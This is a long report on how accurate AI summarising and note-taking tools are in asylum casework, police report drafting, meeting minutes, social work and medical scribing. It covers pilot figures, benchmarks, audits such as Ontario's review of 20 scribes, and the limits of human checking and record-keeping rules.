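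The screening also limits what the pilot can show about the human check. Caseworkers saw only the summaries that had passed, so the pilot didn't test whether they would have noticed the problems in the other 9%. In interviews, none of them felt that a summary had influenced their decision. But people can be wrong about this, like the physicians who missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages and still trusted the messages.

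Of the 60 caseworkers in the first pilot, 26 answered a survey. Only 42% of respondents felt the summary gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure comes from the same survey, it represents six people.

Reviewers used Calibre, the Home Office's quality-checking system, to score a sample of decisions from each group. The share of satisfactory decisions was similar in both, and the reviewers attributed none of the unsatisfactory ones to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool did not affect decision quality, but the pilot was far too small to establish this.

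Asylum decisions vary so much in quality that a modest effect from AI summaries would be hard to detect. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calculated that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025 (the Home Office's own figure was 62%). If AI summaries lowered the rate from 54% to 52%, reviewers would need to score nearly 10,000 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, whereas the pilot's two groups logged 429 cases in total.

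### Checks after the rollout

When an MP asked for the summarising tool's error rates, the minister responsible, Norris, repeated the pilot's figure of 9% in *Asylum* (2026). The tool went live for caseworkers a week later, on 27 April 2026.

Open Rights Group, a digital-rights group that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, published newer figures in its October 2026 investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which drew on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information requests. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, which is 15% of the original 203.

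If the experts chose the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate at first review is plausibly between 17% and 28%, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 9%. But the cases and the review standard may have changed, so the figures don't show that the tool has got worse.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the ministry's rule for these checks. A summary fails if the experts decide it isn't useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency (factual accuracy). The experts also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail.

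A summary could omit the threat that made the applicant flee and still pass under this rule. Experts would probably call many such summaries useless, so the rule may catch some serious omissions indirectly. But the 22% is not an omission rate, and the Home Office hasn't published the relevance scores that would help estimate one. In the pilot, missing information was itself a reason to remove a summary.

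Illingworth reports 139 passes and 45 failures among the 203 summaries, which leaves 19 without a stated result. Excluding those 19, the first-review failure rate would be 24%.

The experts probably checked more than the 0.3% of summaries that Open Rights Group reports for this period. The group based its figure on about 70,000 cases, an average of 17,515 a month over four months, but the tool had been live for only about three months by the end of July. The monthly average may also count some cases more than once, since only about 58,500 people or families were awaiting a first decision in October 2025.

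A random sample of 203 summaries would give a useful estimate of the failure rate whether the Home Office had produced 10,000 or 70,000. The small share sampled still matters because specialists screened every summary in the pilot, but most now reach caseworkers without that check.

An MP asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim, and said in another answer that they must read all the evidence before deciding. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nothing requires caseworkers to check the summary against its source. Norris's second answer and this objection can both be true, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary.

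Illingworth points out a tension between that duty and the time saving. The 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript, which caseworkers must still read. A summary might help them read faster by showing them what to look for, but it could also lead them to skim past a fact it omits. The pilot didn't measure how much of the transcript caseworkers read.

Asylum applicants are well placed to notice when a summary of their interview omits a fact, but they never see the summary. Illingworth notes that they can correct the interview record, but the Home Office doesn't tell them that it has used AI to summarise it. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group warns that denying applicants the chance to correct inaccurate summaries may breach data-protection law. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. That count excludes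 any bad summaries that caseworkers noticed but didn't report.

A summary can only reproduce what is in the transcript, and the borders inspector found interviewers asking applicants to limit their answers and failing to explore important facts. Inspectors also found that staff had inappropriately used general chatbots such as Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters. A test of the official tool would miss any errors those chatbots introduced.

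In October 2026, the Home Office said it was committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspector was considering whether to investigate the Home Office's asylum tools. Illingworth notes that the UK's courts and prosecution services have listed their own summarising tools on a public register of government algorithms, but the asylum tool doesn't yet appear there. A register entry discloses that a tool exists but can't replace a measured error rate.

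### How Draft One writes a police report

Draft One is a report-writing product from Axon, a US company that also dominates the market for police body cameras. ACLU (2024), the American Civil Liberties Union, describes how it works:

1. The officer selects a body-camera video.
2. The software transcribes the audio.
3. A language model, GPT-4 at the time, turns the transcript into a first-person narrative in the usual format of a police report.
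4. The officer edits the narrative.

Axon says that Draft One writes its drafts strictly from the audio transcript, in a statement quoted by Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. The drafts therefore can't describe something that the camera recorded but nobody mentioned. If a man silently drops a bag, the officer has to add that to the report. An auditor who checked the report against only the transcript would wrongly count the bag as an invented detail, so an audit of police reports also needs the video.

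Because the report is written in the first person, a draft can also make claims about what the officer perceived. A transcript can show that the officer shouted "drop the knife", but not that the officer saw one. If a draft turned the shout into "I saw a knife", the officer would have to remember whether that was true, and reading the claim first might affect the memory. Speech recognition errors could also enter the draft, and street recordings are often noisier than those from a consulting room.

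Axon says an officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains fully responsible for its contents. As with medical notes, an edit doesn't show that the officer noticed the errors.

### Why the first draft matters

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation of Draft One that drew on police records and Axon's manuals. EFF found that it was often impossible to tell whether the AI or the officer had written a given part of a report. EFF says no record shows whether an inaccuracy or lie in a report came from the officer or the AI.

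Some police departments couldn't identify which of their reports contained AI text. According to EFF's guide to requesting police records, Politico asked seven agencies in September 2024 and found that administrators lacked the technical ability to do this. Six months later, the police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it still had no way to search for such reports.

Axon defends the design as a copy of existing practice, in which "only the final, approved report is saved and discoverable". Police departments have not usually kept officers' rough drafts, but a final report written entirely by an officer still shows what the officer chose to say. If a language model wrote part of the report, deleting the draft removes the evidence of who wrote what.

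The recording can still show that a signed report is wrong. Suppose three police departments each sign 100 AI-drafted reports, and an auditor finds one error in each of 10 reports from every department. These are three ways it could have happened, with invented numbers:

| Department | Errors in the drafts | Errors officers corrected | Errors officers added | Errors in the signed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
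| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The residual error rate is 10% in all three departments, but they need different remedies. Officers in department A miss every error in the drafts. Officers in department B catch 75% of the errors, but the tool makes so many that the residual rate is still 10%. In department C, the drafts have no errors, and the officers introduce all the errors in the signed reports. An auditor with only the recordings and the signed reports can't tell the departments apart.

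Running the recording through the tool again wouldn't reliably recover the missing draft. A language model can produce different text from the same transcript, as ChatGPT-4 did when researchers gave it each medical consultation three times. The company may also have changed the model since the officer wrote the report.

The missing draft also matters in individual cases, because an officer questioned in court about a false sentence could blame the AI, and the defence would have no document to test that explanation. An honest officer who had merely missed an invented detail couldn't show that the AI had written it.

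### What California requires

California's governor approved a law on these drafts, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025). Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* shows the resulting section of the penal code as updated on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, sets four main requirements for a police report that AI has written fully or in part:

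- The report must name every AI program used and prominently state that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer must sign to verify that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- The agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any video or audio it worked from.

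The law defines the first draft as the initial document produced solely by AI. Comparing that draft with the signed report shows what the officer changed, and comparing both with the recording shows which errors the officer caught, missed or added. EFF, which supported the bill, argued that the drafts would help defence lawyers, judges and police supervisors. The head of the state's public defenders' association said in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth", even when they contain errors.

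SB 524 doesn't require anyone to make those comparisons or publish an error rate. It also doesn't say who may see the draft, so a defence lawyer would have to rely on other rules to obtain it. The audit trail must identify the recording, but this law doesn't require the agency to keep it. If the recording is gone, an auditor can still see that the officer changed "stepped forward" to "lunged" but may not be able to tell which was right.

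The law also doesn't mention the transcript used to generate the draft. Without the transcript, an auditor could find an error in the first draft but might not be able to tell whether the speech recogniser or the language model caused it. If an officer generates several versions, the definition appears to cover only the first.

The law's definition covers systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so the law may not apply when an officer types notes into a general chatbot and pastes the result into a report. In that case, the officer might not have to keep the chatbot's version.

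SB 524 also states that an AI draft is not an officer's statement. If a suspect "stepped forward" in the draft but "lunged" in the final report, a lawyer probably can't present the change as the officer contradicting an earlier statement, but can still ask why the officer changed the wording.

### How a standard for evidence differs

Medical reviewers often don't count a dropped hedge as an error. In the census of three medical scribes, the strict panel rejected nearly all the suspected errors in which a note presented a plan as done or a possibility as definite. The same standard would be risky for evidence. If an asylum applicant says "I think it was March" but the summary has only "in March", the applicant may appear to have contradicted themselves when a later document gives the month as April.

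Rules that accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences also need to be narrower. If a witness says "he pushed past me" and the writer records this as "he assaulted me", the writer has replaced a description with a legal conclusion, which is for a court to reach. A faithful summary can use different words from the speaker, but a reviewer should reject a paraphrase that makes an accusation stronger or a witness sound more certain. Quotations need an even stricter check, because readers will assume the speaker used those exact words.

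Severity is also harder to grade in advance. A doctor can usually recognise that a penicillin allergy matters more than a vitamin supplement. In a legal case, the importance of a detail depends on what the parties dispute, and they may not know what that will be when the officer signs the report. The colour of a jacket could be trivial until the defence argues that the police arrested the wrong man. An auditor who checks only the details that seem important at the time could miss one that later affects the outcome.

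The person who approves the record may also benefit from an error. A police officer who used force has more reason to correct a draft that makes the suspect seem calm than one that makes the suspect seem threatening. Doctors can have a stake in their notes too, for example if a patient complains or a bill depends on an examination. Asylum caseworkers have less personal stake in the applicant's account, but they work under pressure. Of the 252 who answered the inspector's 2025 survey, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output.

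An average catch rate can hide this kind of selective checking. Suppose a set of police drafts contains 50 errors that favour the officer and 50 that favour the suspect. If officers corrected 10 of the first kind and 40 of the second, the overall catch rate would be 50%, but the signed reports would still contain 40 errors that favour the officer and 10 that favour the suspect. An auditor therefore needs to record whom each error favours as well as whether the officer corrected it.

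## Meeting minutes and social work notes

While a police report or an asylum interview mostly records one person's account, minutes have to record what a group decided, and the group may change its mind several times before the meeting ends.

Suppose three people are planning a charity's open day. Ana suggests moving it to 14 June, and Ben offers to book the hall. Ten minutes later, Chloe mentions that builders will be working on the hall roof until July. "Oh, forget it then," says Ana. "Let's leave things as they are until they've finished." An AI summary might read: "The team agreed to move the open day to 14 June. Ben will book the hall."

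The summary presents a proposal as a decision and omits the real decision, which was to wait. Ben might therefore book a hall that has no roof. A checker who looked for the date, the hall and Ben's offer in the transcript would find all three, but could easily miss Ana's withdrawal because it comes later and mentions neither the open day nor the date. One of the medical scribes made a similar mistake when it recorded a thumb splint that the doctor had already replaced with a wrist brace.

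The number of speakers adds to the difficulty. If somebody says "I'll do that", the software has to work out who spoke and which task they meant. People also think aloud in meetings, so "we could always ask the council" might be a proposal or a complaint. Silence afterwards may not mean agreement.

An action item in the minutes is useful only if the task, the owner and the deadline are all correct. A summary that names the wrong owner would still get two of the three facts right, but the work might never get done.

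### Benchmarks and error types

Much of the research on meeting summaries uses two collections of transcripts. QMSum (2021) covers academic, business and parliamentary meetings, with summaries that answer specific questions about them. MeetingBank (2023) pairs US city council meetings with passages from their official minutes. Researchers who score an AI summary against those passages assume that the minutes are right.

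*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) tested summaries of what people had said about a particular topic. Human reviewers labelled each summary sentence according to whether the dialogue supported it. Models of every size made many factual errors. GPT-4 and other language models also did poorly when asked for a yes-or-no judgement of accuracy, and specialised fact-checking software could do better. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The dialogues were also short, at most about 1,000 words, while a long meeting can run to many thousands.

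*What's Wrong?* (Kirstein et al., 2024) divides meeting-summary errors into nine types, which people marked in 170 summaries. Besides hallucination, the types include irrelevant text, events in the wrong order and confusion about who or what a sentence refers to. A total omission leaves out a whole topic, while a partial omission mentions the topic without the important details, as in "The team discussed the open day."

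None of the nine types specifically covers withdrawn proposals. *What's under the hood* (2024), by the same group, defines hallucination to include misrepresenting real events, and incorrect reasoning as drawing conclusions that the discussion doesn't support. The open-day summary fits both definitions. An organisation that wants to know how often its minutes contain cancelled decisions would therefore have to count those decisions separately.

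Software that looks for many types of error can confuse them or overlook some. Kirstein's group tried to reduce this problem with MESA, a tool described in *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024). MESA uses a separate GPT-4 evaluator for each of eight error types, counting both kinds of omission as one, and has several AI agents discuss the scores.

*Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) later used MESA to score a method that extracts facts from the transcript, verifies them and groups them by theme before writing the summary. The hallucination score, where lower is better, fell from 3 to 1 on QMSum meetings and from 4 to 1 on another collection, FAME. The omission score fell by about 2 points, also to 1.

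Those improvements are surprising because listing the facts first produced the most hallucinations when Asgari and colleagues tried it on medical notes. The verification step may explain the difference, though the models and the material also differed. MESA's scores rate how badly each type of error affects a summary. They don't show how many summaries still contained an error or whether any of those errors concerned a decision.

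### How much the models leave out

A newer test measured omissions and unsupported statements separately. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, gave 28 language models 300 transcripts from QMSum, MeetingBank and ECTSum, a collection of company earnings calls. The meetings had eight speakers on average and were roughly 8,000 words long. The only instruction was to summarise the conversation.

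Google's Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts in each transcript, about 20 per meeting. DeepSeek-V3.2 then checked which of those facts each summary contained, and whether the transcript supported each statement in the summary. Zhou and colleagues did the same for 300 medical conversations, some of them from PriMock57 and ACI-Bench. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Key facts missing, meetings | Key facts missing, medical | Unsupported statements, meetings | Unsupported statements, medical |
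|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3% | 8.8% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.4% | 19.8% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.1% | 18.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 63.5% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.8% | 28.2% | 2.1% | 3.8% |

All five models left out at least about twice the share of key facts in meetings that they did in medical conversations, but they made fewer unsupported statements in meetings. Of the 20 key facts in a typical meeting, GPT-5 missed about 4 and GPT-4o missed about 13. A buyer who compared only their hallucination rates would see little difference between them.

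DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, omitted far fewer facts than DeepSeek-V3 but included slightly more unsupported statements. Zhou and colleagues found this trade-off in several other pairs of models.

The omission figures are probably more reliable than the figures for unsupported statements. DeepSeek-V3.2 closely matched human judgments on whether a summary contained a key fact. It was less accurate at judging whether the transcript supported a statement, with an average accuracy of 87% across supported and unsupported statements. If it wrongly rejected even 2% of supported statements, those errors alone could account for the 1.8% of GPT-5's statements judged unsupported.

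The omission figures depend on which facts Gemini selected as important. People reviewed only the facts that Gemini had proposed and then rejected, so about 94% of the key facts for meetings had no human check. Nobody who had attended the meetings said what the minutes needed to include.

A commercial tool could do better than these models because its instructions can ask specifically for decisions and actions. GPT-4o may have missed so much partly because its instructions didn't specify how much detail to include. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may omit less. But the scores don't measure decisions separately, and a summary could capture 19 of 20 key facts and still get the main decision wrong.

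### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

Social workers now use similar software for home visits, case meetings and supervision sessions. The most widely reported tool in the UK is Magic Notes, from Beam. More than 100 councils have been piloting it, according to the innovation charity Nesta.

In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of these tools. One of its researchers, Oliver Bruff, described the work in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The team conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with senior managers and technical experts. The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland.

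One social worker found that a draft reported signs of suicidal thoughts, although the person had never mentioned any. The social worker removed the statement before it reached the official record. Other drafts had wrong names, or described the weather or a family's pets when the important subject was a child's distress at their parents' arguments. Some described children in language that one social worker called "horrific".

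Some errors got past the human check. In Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, one interviewee says that wrong names and somebody's remarks about their cat ended up on a child's file because a colleague hadn't proofread properly. According to Bruff, people reported seeing such errors in colleagues' work, but nobody reported any in their own records. Some interviewees may have been more careful than their colleagues, but they couldn't report errors they hadn't noticed.

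Some social workers checked drafts line by line and saved no time, while others spent two minutes looking for obvious mistakes. CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, says in its summary of the study that some staff spent an hour checking. It adds that some councils ban the tools for statutory assessments and safeguarding, while others allow these uses if a worker reviews the output.

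This variation also matters for public consent. In a survey experiment that Jed Meers of the University of York presented at the same webinar, carers who read about a social care assessment had a much lower opinion of the process if the description didn't say that a social worker had checked the AI summary. "Checked by a social worker" would be true of both a two-minute skim and an hour's review, though they are very different safeguards.

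The interviews can't show how often errors occur, because the sample was small and the interviewers didn't compare records with recordings. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026), the institute's associate director, acknowledges that the tools might produce notes as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's. She says councils have no detailed comparison of different tools' accuracy or bias.

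Councils mostly measured efficiency, such as hours saved, assessments completed and waiting lists. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could move from one home visit a day to two. If councils use the saved time for extra visits, staff will have less time for checking. Parker argues that councils should protect time for review.

### What councils and vendors measured

Published evaluations also emphasise efficiency. The table gives the main results of five pilots, four of Magic Notes and one of Minute, which the UK government built. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes the three-council evaluation, which Beam commissioned and two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute wrote. The results of the other four pilots come from the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* and *Community led innovation in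 local government*, Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* and, for Dumfries and Galloway, the CELCIS webinar.

| Pilot | Time | Staff opinion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swindon, Barnet and Camden | In Swindon, follow-up case notes took 1.5 hours instead of 4 | 4.26 out of 5 | Comments in interviews only |
| Kingston | 50–60% less on notes and assessments | No rating | Above 96% for transcripts |
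| Somerset | About 11 hours a week saved per practitioner | 95% wanted to keep the tool | None |
| Dumfries and Galloway | Up to 9 hours a week saved | Better wellbeing | None |
| Minute, 22 councils | Some users halved their note-taking time | 8.5 out of 10 for likelihood of recommending it | None |

Kingston's accuracy figure beat the council's 85% target, but it applies to the transcripts, not the summaries. If it means 96% of the words were correct, the transcript of an hour of talk at 150 words a minute would contain about 360 wrong words. Most of the errors would probably be harmless, but one could be a wrong name or a missing "not".

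The three-council evaluation describes errors in more detail, although only 11 practitioners gave in-depth interviews. They mentioned misspelled names, details nobody had discussed and assumptions about people's needs. One said the tool had done badly in team meetings about several clients, and that colleagues couldn't recover the missing information by editing. This fits the high omission rates in the meeting benchmark.

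In the same pilot, Swindon's assessment conversations fell from 90 minutes to 35. Staff may have saved some of that time by no longer writing during the conversation. But if people also had less chance to talk, the council could learn less about them even from a note that captured everything they said. Comparing the note with the recording wouldn't reveal this loss.

The reported time savings are far larger than those in the randomised trials of medical scribes. Social workers write long assessments, so they may have more time to save. But Somerset's figure comes from practitioners' own reports, which may overstate the saving. The Department for Education's *Artificial Intelligence AI in case recording* (2025) warns that social workers shift some of their time from writing to checking, and that councils need to measure the net saving.

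Larger government projects have similar gaps. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant, in a trial with 3,549 staff. It used surveys, econometric analysis and interviews to study efficiency, job satisfaction and the quality of work. Those methods can show whether staff think their work has improved, but not whether a meeting summary matches what people said.

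Probation officers used another tool, Justice Transcribe, to summarise more than 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and mid-September 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. The ministry's published statistics come from product analytics (*Justice Transcribe Data*, 2026), which can be used to count summaries but not to check their accuracy. If one in 1,000 summaries contained a serious error that nobody caught, about 1,500 records would be wrong.

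Local Transcribe, the successor to Minute, may produce better evidence. In *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), the UK's local government ministry (MHCLG) promises continuous automated checks of transcription accuracy, summary quality and bias. It had no results to report in July 2026 because councils had not yet started using the tool. The planned checks apply to the drafts, so they won't measure what officers miss when reviewing those drafts.

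Comparing many records could reveal patterns that individual reviewers can't see. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* describes a study in which AI summaries of case notes were more likely to omit or play down women's needs than similar needs in men. A social worker who reads one woman's summary has no matching summary about a man to compare it with, and the summary could be biased even if every sentence in it is accurate.

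### Minutes after approval

Researchers don't seem to have published any audit of the AI-drafted minutes that organisations adopt. The benchmarks score unedited drafts, while the pilots' main results describe how staff used the tools and what they thought of them. Neither shows whether anyone would have corrected the summary of Ana's open day before it became the official record.

Minutes may get a better check than medical notes because several attendees can read the draft, but each might assume that someone else has read it carefully. Attendees might also remember the meeting differently. For example, one might remember withdrawing her proposal, while a colleague who liked it remembers that everyone agreed. The recording could settle the disagreement, unless it has been deleted.

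Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warns that some tools social workers use delete audio within 30 days, according to Legal Futures' *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*. A committee that meets every two months and approves its minutes at the next meeting could no longer check them against such a recording. In a family court, a parent who denied having mentioned suicide would have no recording to support them. Lefley adds that people could also falsely dispute accurate records if they knew the audio was gone.

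## What public auditors found and what regulators require

Most of the council pilots of social work tools didn't measure accuracy. The Canadian province of Ontario did test AI medical scribes before approving them, but gave the results little weight. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), all 20 approved scribes made errors in the test.

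### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, chose the 20 vendors for a list that took effect in April 2025. Clinicians can buy a scribe from the list or use one that isn't on it. During the selection, the agency gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Each bidder ran the recordings through its own scribe and submitted the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

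The auditors ran no tests of their own. They reviewed the evaluators' comments on the approved vendors and grouped the errors:

| Error | Scribes, out of 20 | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated content | 9 | Therapy referrals and blood tests that nobody had mentioned, or a statement that there were "no masses found" |
| Wrong drug | 12 | A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed |
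| Missing mental-health details, in at least one test | 17 | Key details from the recording were not in the note |
| Missing mental-health details, in both tests | 6 | The same problem in both notes |

Some accounts of the audit give a much lower figure for omissions. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), which summarises a talk by Auditor General Shelley Spence, reports incomplete documentation for 30% of vendors. That figure covers only the six vendors whose scribes missed mental-health details in both tests. Another 11 missed them in one test, so 17 of the 20 vendors missed them at least once. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, 23 of the 40 notes were missing these details.

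The audit's chart also uses the count of six scribes with omissions in both tests, beside nine with fabrications and 12 with a wrong drug. The last two counts don't seem to require an error in both tests. The chart therefore makes omissions look like the rarest of the three problems, although they were the most common, as in most of the academic audits.

### How little accuracy counted

Supply Ontario scored bidders out of 530 points. This table combines some of the auditor's categories:

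| What Supply Ontario scored | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including controls on bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
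| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

A vendor needed 371 points, with no minimum for any category at this stage, so it could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. The average approved vendor had 405 points and would have passed without the 12 it earned for accuracy. Accepting the standard contract unchanged could earn a vendor more than twice as many points as producing two perfect notes.

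The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving accuracy, security, privacy and bias more weight in future purchases and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the change in weighting, arguing that the existing weights were appropriate given the mandatory requirements at an earlier stage. But vendors had passed that stage by attesting that they met the requirements, including that the scribe generated comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future, but in its reply it mentioned security and privacy controls and not accuracy.

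### What two conversations can and can't show

Two conversations can show that a scribe makes a certain kind of error, but they are far too few to estimate how often. A scribe that invents something in one consultation out of five would still have a 64% chance of inventing nothing in two consultations (0.8 × 0.8). For a scribe that invents something in half of all consultations, the chance would be 25%. The 11 scribes with no reported fabrication may therefore be no better than the nine that had any.

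The percentages across vendors show how many scribes made an error, not how often scribes make that error. A wrong drug appeared in the notes of 60% of scribes, but all 20 worked from the same two recordings, so a single drug name that was hard to recognise could account for all 12 errors. Testing 200 scribes on those recordings wouldn't have helped, because the result would still depend on what the two patients and doctors happened to say.

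Using the same recordings for every product makes the comparison fairer, since no vendor had an easier patient. But each vendor had two notes, and a language model can write different notes from the same conversation, so luck could explain many of the differences.

That variation also matters because Supply Ontario didn't watch the vendors produce their notes. The vendors signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the auditor warned that they could have processed the recordings several times. A vendor could then have submitted the best version without editing it. If any did, the test understated how often their scribes make errors. The auditor recommended mandatory live demonstrations, and Supply Ontario agreed to "consider" them.

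As far as the audit shows, the test also didn't deliberately include difficult speech. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they limited bias, for example when a patient has an unfamiliar accent, but didn't ask for test results. It has agreed to require these results in future.

### The replies from the minister and doctors

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said that the errors arose while the province was testing products and that this was "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He also stressed that doctors make the final decisions and that scribes save them about five hours a week (CP24, 2026). CHCH reports that he said practitioners would always review the notes before a decision.

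Crawford is right that the errors arose in testing, and the audit offers no evidence that any of them harmed a patient. But Supply Ontario approved the AI scribes that made them, and testing before approval is meant to show how a product might perform afterwards. His point about review is harder to verify. OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to check the notes, but the province didn't require scribes to make doctors confirm that they had. Nobody has measured what share of the errors doctors catch when they do read the notes.

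Other critics objected that the audit described old software. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, said it was not news that "2024-era scribes hallucinated" (*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). He added that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes, and he defended the procurement as a rare case of government leadership.

The test's age limits what it can show about the scribes doctors use now, but in the 2026 census of three commercial scribes, a strict review still confirmed an error in 31% of notes. If scribes change this quickly, a province also needs to repeat its tests, because an approval based on a 2024 version is weak evidence of how a 2026 version performs. Participants at the C.D. Howe Institute meeting likewise concluded that the tools need regular evaluation.

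Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes and research health technology, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that coverage of hallucinations missed a more serious finding, that Supply Ontario relied too heavily on what vendors said about themselves. Eleven of the 20 vendors had submitted no independent security audit or certification, and five had submitted no threat or privacy assessments. Raza and Spithoff add that journalists later found one approved vendor had used testimonials from doctors who didn't exist.

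Their criticism is mostly about security and privacy, but it also applies to accuracy. An error in a vendor's note is believable because the vendor had no reason to put it there, but an error-free note is weaker evidence if nobody observed how the vendor produced it.

A later national programme, run by Canada Health Infoway, did include live demonstrations. It funded AI scribes for up to 10,000 primary care clinicians and had supported more than 11.5 million patient visits by June 2026. An independent evaluation found that about 90% of clinicians considered the scribes valuable, but the C.D. Howe Institute's summary of the programme includes no error rates.

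### The recommendation to confirm every review

The Auditor General of Ontario also recommended that AI scribes require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario said it agreed, but committed only to studying with vendors whether future purchases could include this feature. Doctors who already use one of the 20 approved scribes might therefore see no change.

When Spence saw her own doctor about her voice, the doctor was using a scribe, and Spence said, "Please look at the transcript when you're done," according to Canadian Healthcare Technology. That is a stronger check than the one she recommended for the province, because a doctor could truthfully confirm having reviewed a note without opening the transcript.

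### Two US reviews

Ontario had test results to examine. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) reports that the US has few independent studies of how accurate these tools are. GAO adds that hospitals may be unable to independently assess a scribe that keeps neither the recording nor the transcript.

GAO's document is a short briefing for legislators and explicitly not an audit, so it contains no new measurements. It also gives a financial reason to check the notes, because scribes could record more diagnoses and services than clinicians would have, which could increase what insurers pay. GAO doesn't recommend a particular rule, and says policymakers need more information about the tools' performance to decide how much oversight is appropriate.

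The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is piloting a product called Ambient AI Scribe. It also gives staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and a clinician can paste a visit transcript into either one and ask for a note. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and found that 56 were for writing clinical notes.

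VA classifies the scribe as "high-impact", so federal rules require testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, staff training and human oversight. It didn't classify the chat tools that way, so they had none of these safeguards, even though staff used them for much the same task. VA leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

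VA also had no way to identify which records AI had helped to write. The inspectors searched its patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that AI caused no harm, because the system had no category for AI and staff who reported a wrong dose might not have known that a chat tool had written it.

VA OIG didn't measure error rates in either kind of tool, so its review can't show whether the scribe's safeguards led to better notes. It recommended that VA define which clinical uses of chat tools are acceptable, consider giving those tools the scribe's safeguards, and add AI to patient safety monitoring. VA accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two in full, with a target date of April 2027 for all three.

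The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to review interview transcripts and other evidence. They say they confirmed that its output was faithful to the sources, but they do not say how, or how many errors they found.

### When a scribe is a medical device

If a scribe counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must monitor it after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator. Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), decides this by the product's intended purpose. The instructions, labels and advertising define that purpose. These examples are from the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026):

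| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions named in the conversation | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter for the clinician to review | No |
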